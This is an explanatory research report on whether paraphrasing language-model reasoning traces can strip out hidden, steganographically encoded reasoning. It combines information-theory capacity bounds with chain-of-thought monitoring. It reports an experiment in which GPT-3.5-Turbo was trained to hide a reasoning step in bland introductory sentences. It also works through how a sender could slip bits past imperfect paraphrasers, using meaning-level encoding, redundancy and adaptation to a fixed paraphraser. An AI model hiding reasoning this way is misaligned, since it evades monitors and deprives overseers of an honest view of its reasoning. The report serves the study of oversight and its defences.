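# How much hidden information can survive paraphrasing

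## What paraphrasing is meant to stop, and how hidden information is counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. Researchers call this writing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because it is mostly in plain language, an overseer can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on the task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in such monitoring, though they expected it to miss some misbehaviour and thought the opportunity might be fragile. It is now common for one language model to review another's actions, chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI researchers call monitorability a core pillar of the company's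 safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and say they have so far relied partly on the chain of thought for it (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

All of this assumes that the overseer sees the information the model uses. But the same thought can be worded in many ways, and the choice of words could carry a message that a reader who cares only about the thought will not notice. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, or linguistic steganography when the visible message is text. Encoded reasoning is when a model hides steps of its own reasoning this way, so that it can use them later but a human reader cannot see them.

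In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide a reasoning step in its answers. They gave it political questions from users whose leanings it could work out only by first calculating the year of an election. The model learned to begin its answer with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, each standing for one election year, which a reader would have taken for padding. Its answers matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it had to answer with no intermediate step. A randomly chosen introduction gave no such benefit, so the gain came from the hidden year and not from the extra words. Roger and Greenblatt taught the model this trick on purpose, and it failed to learn it properly in two of six training runs.

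The proposed defence is to have a second model, a paraphraser, reword the trace before anything else uses it. If the message was in the wording, rewording should damage it. Working out how much of the message survives means measuring information, and most of the tools for that are older than language models.

### Covert channels and wardens

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described the general problem in computer security. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can encode data in the bill that its owner has to receive. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect as changes in its own speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved "covert" for channels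 like the system load, which nobody meant to carry information. The term now covers any unintended or prohibited way of passing information. The wording of a reasoning trace can be a covert channel in that wider sense, but in Lampson's scheme it is closer to the bill, because overseers want the trace and its proper content can conceal other information.

Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as quite impractical. Masking, under which the customer rather than the program determines everything that goes into the channel, would also be sufficient. A less demanding option, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, was to bound the channel's capacity. Paraphrasing combines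 masking and bounding. The overseer's model masks the wording by choosing the words, but the reasoning model still chooses the meaning, and the information that still gets through has to be bounded.

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described what became the standard version of the problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden controls the only route between their cells and lets their letters through on condition that he can read them, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes the story as partly a ruse to get academics to look at an arms control problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and a sensor meant to report the number of missiles must not be able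 to secretly transmit their location.

The smallest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) carries a single hidden bit. Suppose that two encrypted texts both decrypt to the same message. The inspecting party decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the message it expected, and correctly concludes that the decrypted message hides nothing. The intended receiver also notes which of the two texts arrived, and so learns one more bit. Linguistic steganography does the same with two sentences that have the same meaning in place of the two encrypted texts.

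A passive warden only reads the traffic and raises an alarm, while an active warden alters it. Anderson and Petitcolas's historical examples of active wardens include postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The edit had kept the meaning, but the reply suggests that the exact wording mattered. A paraphraser automates this kind of rewording and applies it to every sentence.

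Both prisoners can be the same model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that hides reasoning as communicating with itself through its trace. The model is the sender when it writes the trace and the receiver when it reads it back. It doesn't need to agree on a code with another party beforehand, but it must still have acquired one during training.

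### The chain from message to decoded message

Four objects describe the whole arrangement:

M → X → Y → M′

The sender writes a text X that contains both the open content and a hidden message M, the payload. A paraphraser rewrites X as Y, and the receiver reads Y and produces M′, its best guess at M. Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing with this setup. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random bit string in the answer, a paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string from the question and the rewritten answer.

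Using a random string for M matters because the receiver can't work out any of it from the question. In real reasoning, the receiver sees the question and may be able to work out part of M without the hidden message. If the message is "the total is 40" and the receiver can do the sum itself, a correct M′ doesn't prove that any information passed through the channel. Only what the receiver learns beyond the question counts.

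### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a choice. For a choice X whose options x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely synonyms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to identify one of eight messages. Real synonyms are not equally likely. If a writer uses one of the eight half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits. The choice can carry at most that much if the sender keeps to those proportions so that the text looks normal, or the full 3 bits if the sender doesn't mind the text looking odd.

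The choices add up over a whole text. Roger and Greenblatt measured answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open model, to varied instructions and found an average entropy of 783 bits in 1,274 bytes of text. That would be enough for a hidden message of almost 98 bytes if every choice the model made could help encode it and nobody interfered with the text. After paraphrasing, the schemes they tried conveyed an average of no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte.

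Mutual information says how much one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about M before the receiver looks, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(M; M′) = H(M) − H(M | M′).

In the earlier example of eight equally likely synonyms, the receiver learns all 3 bits if the text arrives unchanged, and nothing if the paraphraser replaces all eight with one standard word. If the paraphraser instead groups the synonyms into four pairs and picks at random from the pair that contains the original word, the receiver can identify the pair but not the word, and so learns 2 of the 3 bits. This paraphraser changes the word half the time but removes only a third of the information, so the number of words changed is a poor guide to how much information is lost.

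Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel, and an overseer cannot count on the sender using it badly. Capacity is the highest mutual information between the channel's input and output that any way of choosing the input can achieve. Claude Shannon proved that sender and receiver can communicate at any rate below capacity with as small a chance of error as they like, if they spread the message over enough uses of the channel. He also proved that they cannot do this at rates above capacity. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) applied this measure to computer security, where earlier methods could show that a leak existed but not how large it was.

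Two simple channels do much of the work in what is known about paraphrasing. In the first, each use carries one bit, and with probability p the bit arrives flipped. A paraphraser behaves like this when it swaps one of two synonyms for the other. With evenly used inputs the output has 1 bit of entropy, and H(p) of that is noise, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p). The capacity is therefore

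C = 1 − H(p).

A channel that flips each bit independently with probability p has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0.5. At p = 1 the capacity is a full bit again, because a receiver who knows that every bit was flipped can flip them all back.

Millen reached the same formula from a toy machine. One user sends by flipping a switch or leaving it alone, a second user reads the switch, and a third flips it for unrelated reasons. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an even or odd number of times, the capacity is zero. If the second user knows what the third user did, the capacity is one bit. Likewise, a paraphraser's rewording counts as noise only to the extent that the receiver cannot predict it.

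The other channel erases. With probability e the bit does not arrive, and the receiver can see that it is missing. A paraphraser behaves like this when it recasts a sentence so thoroughly that the place where the choice stood has gone. A fraction e of the bits is lost, the rest arrive intact, and the capacity is

C = 1 − e.

The two formulas give results that differ more than the formulas' shape suggests. The table gives the total capacity, in bits, of an example trace with 1,000 independent choices between two equally natural wordings. For some share of these choices, the paraphraser ignores the original and picks a wording at random. Half of the random picks match the original by chance, so p is half of that share.

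| Share of choices redrawn | Receiver cannot tell which (flips) | Receiver can tell which (erasures) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 531 | 800 |
| 50% | 189 | 500 |
| 80% | 29 | 200 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Knowing where the damage is helps the receiver a great deal, and helps more as the damage grows. The 80% row also shows that a rewrite that looks thorough can still let information through. The receiver reads each choice correctly only 60% of the time, not far from guessing, yet 29 bits get through. Lampson had made the same point about signals sent through the load on a machine. With the right encoding, any nonzero effect can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

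### Why a paraphraser is open to analysis

Nobody can list every code a model might use, so testing paraphrasing against known schemes cannot show how much information would survive under an unknown one. Roger and Greenblatt had to write their hiding schemes by hand, and they conceded that an advanced model might find better ones after long training.

The data-processing inequality gets around this. If each step in the chain M → X → Y → M′ depends only on the output of the step before it, no later step can add information about M:

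I(M; M′) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

No receiver, however capable, can recover information that the paraphraser has removed, whatever code it shares with the sender. In the example of the four pairs, the third bit cannot be recovered. An analyst can therefore study how much Y still depends on X instead of examining individual codes. An upper limit on that dependence also limits how much hidden information any code can convey. This limit may be high, because Y has to keep the meaning of X, and a sender can encode a message in the choice of meaning as well as in the choice of words.

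The inequality holds only if Y is the only route from M to the receiver. A model has a second route if it reads the paraphrase but retains its internal state from when it wrote the original, or if it takes some action between writing and reading and can later see the result. Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it be memoryless. The counterpart here is that the paraphrase must replace the original trace in everything the model goes on to use.

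Capacity also overestimates how much hidden information a real model can receive, because it assumes the best possible receiver. This error is in the overseer's favour. Shannon's measures count all the information in a text, whether or not anyone can extract it. Anwar and colleagues point out that encrypting a text may preserve all its information yet make it useless to a reader with limited computing power. They instead measure usable information, which they define relative to what a particular reader can do. A rewrite can add usable information. For example, they trained a paraphraser that turned a model's private codewords into text that a second model could use without the code.

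### Detection, destruction and presence

Arguments about reasoning traces often conflate three questions: whether models hide content in the traces, whether a warden can detect such content, and whether the warden can destroy it. Answering either of the last two does not answer the first.

In the prisoners' problem, the classical version of this contest, the warden wins by detecting that a letter carries a hidden message, which requires knowing what an ordinary letter looks like. Anwar and colleagues consider this requirement circular for reasoning traces, because to collect a sample of innocent traces, one must already be able to tell which traces are innocent. Strange wording is not a reliable sign either. They reproduce a trace from OpenAI's o3 model with a strange choice of words, and say it is unclear whether the words are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A well-hidden message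 can also look entirely normal.

A trace may have room for hundreds of hidden bits and contain none. Whether it contains any depends on the particular model and its training, not on the trace's capacity. Anwar and colleagues describe the steganographic abilities of current models as nascent.

A paraphraser is meant to destroy hidden messages. Anderson and Petitcolas found the same aim in attacks on copyright marks, where everyone may know that the mark is there and the attacker succeeds by making it useless. A paraphraser rewrites every trace, innocent or not, so its operators don't need to know what a suspicious one looks like. But if a model did hide a message, they can't learn that from the rewrite itself, which may have removed only some of the message or all of it.

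## What a perfect paraphraser removes and what it must leave

Before any rewriting, a text's capacity for hidden information depends on how many different texts the sender can get past the warden. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, describe a detector by its permissible set, which is the set of all texts that it passes as innocent. If the warden is passive and the channel is noiseless, the receiver gets exactly what the sender wrote, so every permissible text can stand for a different message. Harmsen and Pearlman proved that the capacity is then the largest entropy the sender's texts can have while staying inside the set. Entropy is largest when the sender uses all permissible texts equally often, so a set P of permissible texts can carry

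C = log₂ |P|

bits per text, where |P| is the number of texts in the set.

The logarithm makes life hard for a warden who relies on detection. Harmsen and Pearlman's toy detector reads strings of 0s and 1s and raises an alarm if more than half of the symbols are 1s. It passes 11 of the 16 strings of length four, so the capacity falls from 4 bits to about 3.5. When the length is an odd number it rejects exactly half of all strings, and this costs the sender one bit however long the string is. To cut a 100-bit channel to 50 bits, a detector would have to reject all but one text in 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. (The calculation assumes that the sender knows how the detector works, which Harmsen and Pearlman describe as the worst case.)

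A warden who keeps records can detect hidden messages even when each text looks innocent, if the texts as a group occur in the wrong proportions. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, therefore require texts with hidden messages to have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary texts, so that no statistical test can tell them apart. This requirement lowers the limit from log₂ |P| to the entropy of ordinary text, H(X). According to *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025), an ideal coder hides exactly H(X) bits on average.

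### How close linguistic steganography comes to the limit

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods. Older methods alter an existing text, for example by swapping words for synonyms or restructuring sentences. They can hide only a little information because a text has a limited number of places where a change would read naturally, and statistical tests can often detect the changes. Newer methods have a language model write the whole text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Normally a random number determines which token comes next, but these methods use the hidden message instead.

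Hiding a message in a choice among natural texts is an older idea than large language models. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), Hopper, von Ahn and Langford had the sender draw ordinary texts from their natural source until a secret key matched one to the message. They proved that no warden with realistic computing power can distinguish the result from ordinary text, given a standard cryptographic assumption and a sender who can sample perfectly. But each extra bit in a block doubles the expected number of draws, so a 20-bit block takes about a million draws. A language model avoids most of this work because it supplies the probabilities directly. Yan and colleagues compare six provably secure methods, and the four published since 2023 all preserve the model's distribution exactly at every step.

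Hopper and colleagues also proved an upper limit for schemes that hide a fixed number of bits per block. The limit is the min-entropy, the number of bits in the most probable text. If that text naturally appears one time in 2ᵏ and the sender has more than 2ᵏ possible messages, at least one message must produce the text less often than it naturally appears, and a warden who can test many messages will notice. In the previous section's example of eight synonyms, one of which a writer uses half the time, the min-entropy is 1 bit, while the Shannon entropy H(X) is about 2.4. A scheme that hides few bits in common texts and many in rare ones can still average H(X). *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes a measure of how near a scheme comes to H(X), the "information utilization rate", which divides the bits hidden and correctly recovered by the information in the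 tokens.

These schemes come close to the limit only if the text arrives intact. To read the message, the receiver runs the same model on the same prompt and recovers the message from the choice made at each step. If somebody changes one word, the receiver's model computes different probabilities for everything that follows, because its context has changed. The schemes can break even without a warden, because the same sentence can often be divided into tokens in more than one way, and the receiver may divide it differently from the sender. Yan and colleagues list this among the field's open engineering problems, along with small differences in how computers run the same model's calculations.

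The tokenization problem is also a small version of the paraphrasing problem. Two token sequences that print the same sentence are identical to anyone who sees only the text, so the choice between them cannot carry information. The 2025 disambiguation paper therefore calculates capacity over visible strings, not token sequences. A paraphraser merges texts in the same way, but into far larger groups, because each group contains every text with the same meaning.

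That existing schemes break easily does not show that little can get through, since a sender could give up some capacity to add redundancy.

### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

Let S be the meaning of the text X, and suppose for now that every text has exactly one meaning. Anyone who wants to specify the text can first specify its meaning and then say which of the possible wordings it uses. The entropy divides the same way:

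H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S).

The first term is the meaning share and the second is the wording share.

A perfect paraphraser reads X, keeps S and chooses a new wording by a rule that takes no account of the old one. This adds a link to the chain from message to decoded message:

M → X → S → Y → M′

Only what the receiver learns beyond the question Q counts, so every term is conditional on Q, and the data-processing inequality gives

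I(M; Y | Q) ≤ I(M; S | Q) ≤ H(S | Q).

The first inequality holds because Y depends on the message only through the meaning. The second holds because nothing can reveal more about S than the whole of S. The bound does not include the wording share, so any part of a code carried by the wording is lost. Unlike in Millen's toy machine, knowing every random choice the paraphraser made would not help the receiver, because none of the old wording remains.

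The bound is also achievable. A perfect paraphraser preserves the meaning, so the receiver can still recover it. If the hidden message determines which meaning the sender expresses, all H(S | Q) bits can reach the receiver, and the paraphraser cannot reduce them without changing the meaning.

Suppose a trace has to work out 17 × 24. It could add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, add 24 × 10 and 24 × 7, subtract 24 × 3 from 24 × 20, or subtract 17 from 17 × 25. All four methods give 408, and an overseer would accept any of them. If each has eight equally natural wordings, there are 32 possible texts:

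- before paraphrasing, log₂ 32 = 5 bits;
- wording share, log₂ 8 = 3 bits, all of which the paraphraser removes;
- meaning share, log₂ 4 = 2 bits, all of which can stay.

A trace with 20 independent steps like this could carry 100 hidden bits before paraphrasing and 40 after. The paraphraser removes 60% of the capacity, but 40 bits are still enough to specify one of about a trillion messages.

Two bits per step is a maximum. If the model normally uses one method 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, a sender that keeps to those habits has about 1.36 bits available. If the question prescribes the method, H(S | Q) is zero and the sender can convey nothing. The bound is therefore much higher for an open-ended question than for a sum with a set procedure. It also includes all the ordinary variation in honest reasoning, as though a sender could control it.

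A detector can further reduce the hidden information that survives paraphrasing. If an overseer rejects two of the four remaining methods, the hidden information falls from two bits per step to one. Rejecting half of the original 32 texts would also have removed one bit, but it would have left four of the original five. To get this reduction, the overseer has to reject some correct reasoning.

### The part of the message a warden cannot change

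Information-hiding researchers studied messages that a censor can read but must leave intact long before anyone paraphrased reasoning traces. In *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, Craver (1998) considered prisoners who had no chance to agree on a secret key before their imprisonment and whose warden could alter their letters. His solution adds a second channel to the hidden one, which he called supraliminal because the warden can see the information in it but cannot modify it. The meaning of a reasoning trace is supraliminal to a perfect paraphraser. If the trace uses subtraction, the overseer can see that and the paraphraser has to preserve it, but what the choice of subtraction signals remains hidden.

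How much a warden may change depends on what the channel's users need. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, used the term minimal requisite fidelity for a degree of fidelity that users still find acceptable but that destroys covert communication. They contrasted internet protocols with images. Protocols have objectively defined semantics, so a warden can look up which parts of a packet matter and overwrite the rest. They concluded that this can completely eliminate certain covert channels, with high assurance. Images have no such specification, so how much noise a warden can add to them depends on human perception.

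Reasoning traces mix formal expressions with English. Arithmetic and formal logic have rules for deciding whether two expressions are equivalent, so a warden could convert each expression to a standard form and know that no trace of the model's original notation remained. English has no specification of which differences matter. Even in a protocol that has one, overwriting the irrelevant fields leaves the relevant ones unchanged, and a sender with some freedom over their values can still use them to hide information.

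Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, supply the mathematics for grouping expressions by meaning. Their central device is the synonymous mapping, which assigns to each meaning the set of all expressions for it. The sets do not overlap, and together they cover every expression. Niu and Zhang define semantic entropy as the entropy of these sets, taking the probability of a set as the sum of the probabilities of its members:

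Hₛ = −Σ p(set) log₂ p(set).

Semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings, is provably never greater than the ordinary entropy over expressions. In one example, six expressions have probabilities of 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an ordinary entropy of 2.471 bits. The two expressions with probability 0.15 mean the same thing, as do the two with probability 0.1, so there are only four meanings and the semantic entropy is 1.971 bits. The half-bit difference comes from the choice of wording.

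Niu and Zhang wanted to send messages using fewer bits. If the receiver needs only the meaning, a good compressor leaves out the bits that specify the wording. Someone sending a hidden message can use those same bits to carry it. A perfect paraphraser removes the hidden message as Niu and Zhang's compressor removes the redundancy, and both stop at the semantic entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the meaning.

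### Hiding a message in the meaning

Niu and Zhang's theory has no adversary. Huo and Xiang (2026) added one in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*. In their setup, the sender starts with a host, which is content that would exist anyway. For a reasoning trace, the host would be the reasoning the model would have written with nothing to hide. The sender changes some of the host's meanings to carry a message, and a fixed random rule then picks a wording for each meaning. An attacker alters the text, and the receiver tries to recover the message from the meanings of the altered text. Two limits restrict how far the sender may change the host's wording and its meaning, and two more restrict how far the attacker may change the wording and meaning of the sender's text.

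Huo and Xiang proved that the capacity is

C = max min [ I(U; S_Y | K) − I(U; S₀ | K) ],

where the sender maximises and the attacker, who moves second, minimises. U is the code that the sender uses internally, S_Y is the meaning that arrives, S₀ is the meaning of the host and K is any side information that sender and receiver share. The first term is what the receiver learns about the code. The second is the price of fitting the code to a host that the receiver may not know, and it disappears if K includes the host's meaning. The proof covers symbols that come from a finite set and are independent of each other, with an attacker who treats each symbol separately. Sentences in an argument depend on each other, so for real text the theorem is a guide to how the quantities interact, and would need extending before it gave a number.

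An attacker who acts as a perfect paraphraser can only replace an expression with another that has the same meaning. The receiver in this model reads only meanings, so this attacker cannot interfere with the message. The capacity is then limited only by how much the sender may change the host. In Huo and Xiang's example with two symbols, each with its own meaning, the capacity is H(D₀) bits per symbol if the sender may change a fraction D₀ of the host, or about 0.47 bits per symbol if that fraction is a tenth. If the attacker could ignore meaning and flip half of the symbols, the capacity would be zero.

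Huo and Xiang proved that a sender should not always prefer hiding information in meaning to hiding it in wording. If each meaning has only one expression, hiding at the level of meaning is the same as ordinary hiding and has the same capacity. If meanings have several expressions, the two capacities lie within the same upper and lower bounds, and either can be larger. But when both senders face the same attacker and both receivers read the exact text, a sender who controls only the meaning can never do better than one who also controls the wording, because the first has fewer texts to choose from.

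The advantage of hiding in meaning therefore comes from the restriction on the warden, and it shrinks as that restriction loosens. Huo and Xiang proved that the capacity never rises when the warden gets more freedom to change meaning. They illustrate both effects with a three-symbol source in which two symbols are synonyms, using approximate figures to show the trend. If the synonyms are not merged and the warden may change 5% of the meanings, about 0.298 bits per symbol get through. Merging the synonyms lowers this to between 0.187 and 0.266, and the loss is greatest when the two are equally common, which is also when the choice between them has the most entropy. Without merging, letting the warden change 10% of the meanings lowers the figure to 0.211. A paraphraser that occasionally damages the meaning would leave less room for hidden messages than a perfect one, but it would also damage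 honest reasoning.

### "Same meaning" has no sharp boundary

All of these results take the sets of synonymous expressions as given. Huo and Xiang treat them as fixed in advance and known to both sides. Niu and Zhang write of words with "the same or similar meaning", such as "happy, joyful, content, joyous". But their example sentence, "She appeared happy and content", would be redundant if "happy" and "content" meant the same thing.

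The total H(X) does not depend on where the boundaries lie, but the split does. Suppose that a stricter definition S* divides each of the old meanings S into finer ones. Then

H(S*) = H(S) + H(S* | S),

and exactly H(S* | S) bits move from the wording share, which the paraphraser removes, to the meaning share, which it has to keep. The table applies several definitions to the 32 texts about 17 × 24. It assumes that half of the wordings for each method state the result flatly and half sound less sure of it.

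| Texts have the same meaning if they share | Meanings | Wording share, removed | Meaning share, can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| every word | 32 | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| method and degree of confidence | 8 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| method | 4 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| adding or subtracting | 2 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| the result | 1 | 5 bits | 0 bits |

The texts and the sender are the same in every row. Each definition is reasonable for some purpose. A teacher marking the method needs the third, while someone who only wants the product can use the last. A safety monitor may need the second, because it preserves the model's doubts about its answer. A paraphraser that removes those doubts closes part of the channel but also makes the trace less useful to read.

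An overseer can deliberately choose a loose definition of equivalence. A context-aware paraphraser, which also sees the question and keeps only what helps to answer it, can treat two traces as equivalent even if they differ in content, as long as the difference has no bearing on the answer. For example, Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5-Turbo 18 introductory sentences. If all 18 differ in meaning, a paraphraser that preserves everything has to preserve those differences, which can carry up to log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. A paraphraser that recognises the sentences as padding and drops them removes those bits. But it has to identify the padding correctly, and for a long piece of reasoning that may be nearly as hard as doing the reasoning.

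Choosing a definition does not settle every case, because similarity of meaning doesn't divide texts into separate sets. In the series "I am certain", "I am confident", "I am fairly sure", "I am inclined to think", most readers would accept each phrase as a paraphrase of the one before it, but few would accept the last as a paraphrase of the first. Sets that do not overlap must either group all four together or separate two that mean nearly the same thing. Ambiguous sentences cause a different problem because they have more than one meaning, so the text no longer determines S and the simple sum for H(X) fails. Niu and Zhang leave ambiguity to future work.

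The paraphraser itself can define the sets, with two texts counted as equivalent if it would produce every possible output with the same probability from either one. These sets never overlap, and Y depends on X only through them, so with S defined this way the bound H(S | Q) holds for any paraphraser, even a bad one. But the sets may be tiny. A real paraphraser leaves traces of the original wording, so its output probabilities probably shift a little with almost any change in the input. Hardly any two texts are then exactly equivalent, and H(S | Q) rises almost to H(X | Q), the entropy before any rewriting. The bound is still correct but is not useful, because it treats a minute difference in output probabilities the same as a complete change of meaning.

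## Capacity when the paraphraser is imperfect

Real paraphrasers keep some of the original wording. They copy technical terms, leave clear sentences alone or arrive at the same phrase by chance. In information theory, we can model such a paraphraser as a noisy channel. If the new wording depends only weakly on the old, the wording adds little capacity. This capacity is in addition to any bits the sender hides in the meaning.

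Take a kilobyte of text with 200 places where two wordings are equally natural. The paraphraser leaves 10% of these choices untouched and picks the rest again at random. Each choice therefore arrives flipped with a probability of 45%, half of 90%, and has a capacity of

1 − H(0.45) = 1 − 0.9928 = 0.0072 bits,

and all 200 choices together carry about 1.4 bits. That figure is for a receiver who cannot tell which choices survived. A receiver who can tell reads the 20 survivors directly and gets 20 bits.

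The two totals respond differently to a more thorough paraphraser. If a share r of the choices survives, a receiver who can identify the survivors gets r bits per choice. For a receiver who cannot, the capacity when r is small is close to

r² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 r².

Cutting r from 10% to 5% therefore halves the 20 bits to 10, but reduces the 1.4 bits to 0.36.

In every row of the table, the paraphraser leaves 10% of the 200 choices unchanged. The receiver doesn't need to be told which ones if it can infer them from the paraphraser's habits.

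| What the paraphraser does | Total capacity |
|---|---|
| Leaves scattered choices and redraws the others at random | 1.4 bits |
| Copies one sentence in ten (five choices each) and redraws the others | 5.1 bits |
| Leaves scattered choices and always uses the same wording elsewhere | 11.0 bits |
| Copies one passage in ten (20 choices each) and redraws the others | 15.3 bits |
| Leaves scattered choices and lets the receiver see which | 20.0 bits |

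Copying whole sentences or passages helps the receiver because a long run of choices that fits the sender's code is unlikely to be luck. The third row covers a paraphraser that replaces each choice with a standard wording. It would remove all the hidden information if it caught every choice, but if it misses a tenth of them, it leaves nearly eight times as much capacity as a paraphraser that redraws choices at random and misses the same share. This is because any non-standard wording in the output must have come from the original. An overseer who expects some misses should therefore prefer a paraphraser that varies its wording to one that standardizes it.

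### Redundancy and alignment

Even at a capacity of 0.0072 bits per choice, the sender can get a message through by making each bit depend on many choices. The simplest way is to repeat one bit across all 200 choices and have the receiver take a majority vote. Although each choice is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Over ten kilobytes, with 2,000 choices, the majority is wrong only three or four times in a million. More choices make the vote more reliable because the expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number.

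Repetition sends only one bit with those 2,000 choices, which have a capacity of about 14 bits. Better codes come closer to capacity. With any of these codes, a sender can make up for a low rate by writing a longer text, so an overseer has to limit the total hidden information in a whole trace, not just the rate per kilobyte.

All of this assumes the receiver can match each choice in the paraphrase to its place in the original. But paraphrasers also merge sentences, drop clauses and add new ones. A deleted choice, unlike an erased one, leaves no visible gap. If the 50th of 200 choices disappears and the receiver doesn't notice, it will read each of the remaining 150 one place too early.

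Deletion and reordering can remove only a limited amount of information. Suppose that a paraphraser deletes 10% of the choices at random and leaves the others intact. If the receiver could see where the gaps were, the capacity would be 180 bits. Closing the gaps cannot add information, by the data-processing inequality, and it can remove at most the information needed to specify which choices are missing, which is about 94 bits. The capacity is therefore between 86 and 180 bits. By the same reasoning, shuffling ten sentences removes at most log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, and a paraphraser can shuffle only those steps of an argument that make sense in another order.

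Losses of this size matter most when capacity is already small, and they could easily use up the 1.4 bits in the example. Redundancy can restore alignment too, but it uses some of the capacity. The receiver may even have trouble finding where a message starts. In *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, Craver, Li and Yu list the markers that show where a message begins among a warden's most valuable targets, because damage to a short marker can make a long message unreadable. Loss of alignment also occurs in tests of watermark removal.

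### The paraphraser as an opponent

Random noise isn't trying to destroy the message. An overseer is, and can choose the paraphraser accordingly. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, had already described steganography as a game between a hider and an attacker. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, worked out the hiding capacity as the value of such a game. Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, write it as

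C = max min [ I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the original cover text, which exists before the sender hides anything. (It is not the meaning, for which S stood earlier.)
- K is what the sender and receiver share and the attacker does not know, such as a secret key or some information about S.
- U is the codeword that the sender picks to represent the message, taking S and K into account.
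- X, the text that the sender releases, does not appear in the formula but links U to Y.
- Y is the text that reaches the receiver after the attack.

The hider maximises over all ways of producing U and X from S and K that keep the average difference between X and S to at most D₁. The attacker minimises over all rules for turning X into Y that keep the average difference between Y and X to at most D₂. Difference can be measured, for example, as the fraction of wording choices that changed. Huo and Xiang's formula for meanings builds on this game, and its two terms have the same roles here. The first is what the receiver learns about the codeword, and the second, which is subtracted, is what is lost by fitting the codeword to the cover text.

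The "max" stands outside the "min" because the hider commits first. The attacker then chooses an attack knowing the hider's code, but not the message, the cover text or K. Committing first never helps, because the other side can respond. Suppose 100 of the 200 choices are between synonyms and 100 are between two orders of clauses, and the attacker can change a quarter of all choices. That is just enough to redraw every choice of one kind at random, since half of the redrawn choices come out unchanged. If the hider commits to using only synonyms, the attacker redraws the synonyms and nothing gets through. If the attacker commits to redrawing the synonyms, the hider uses the clauses and gets 100 bits through. If both spread their efforts evenly over the two kinds, 38 bits get through.

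A deployed paraphraser is often a fixed model with fixed instructions, and a reasoning model that trains with it in place could adapt to its habits. The hiding capacity is the most information a sender could get past the best attacker allowed by D₂. An ordinary paraphraser may be much weaker than that attacker, so more information than the capacity could get through. According to Moulin and O'Sullivan, the optimal attack solves a rate-distortion problem, which means that it works like a compressor that discards as much information as the distortion limit allows. Asking a paraphraser for fluent sentences with the same meaning does not train it to do this. Many hiding systems in the literature were also poorly optimised, and Moulin and O'Sullivan found that they operated far below capacity.

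### Hiding perfectly under attack

In the game so far, X can look unusual as long as it stays close to S. Wang and Moulin added their requirement of a perfect statistical match with ordinary text, and proved that the capacity formula keeps its form. The hider has fewer strategies, so the capacity cannot rise. It stays the same when all symbols are equally likely and the measure of difference treats them alike, as with two-way choices between equally natural wordings.

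Wang and Moulin give explicit formulas for that case, which the table applies to the 200 choices. In the middle column, the sender starts from an existing text and may change 10% of its choices. In the last column, the sender writes the text from scratch.

| Choices the warden may change | Sender edits an existing text | Sender writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94 bits | 200 bits |
| 10% | 28 bits | 106 bits |
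| 25% | 8 bits | 38 bits |
| 45% | 0.3 bits | 1.4 bits |

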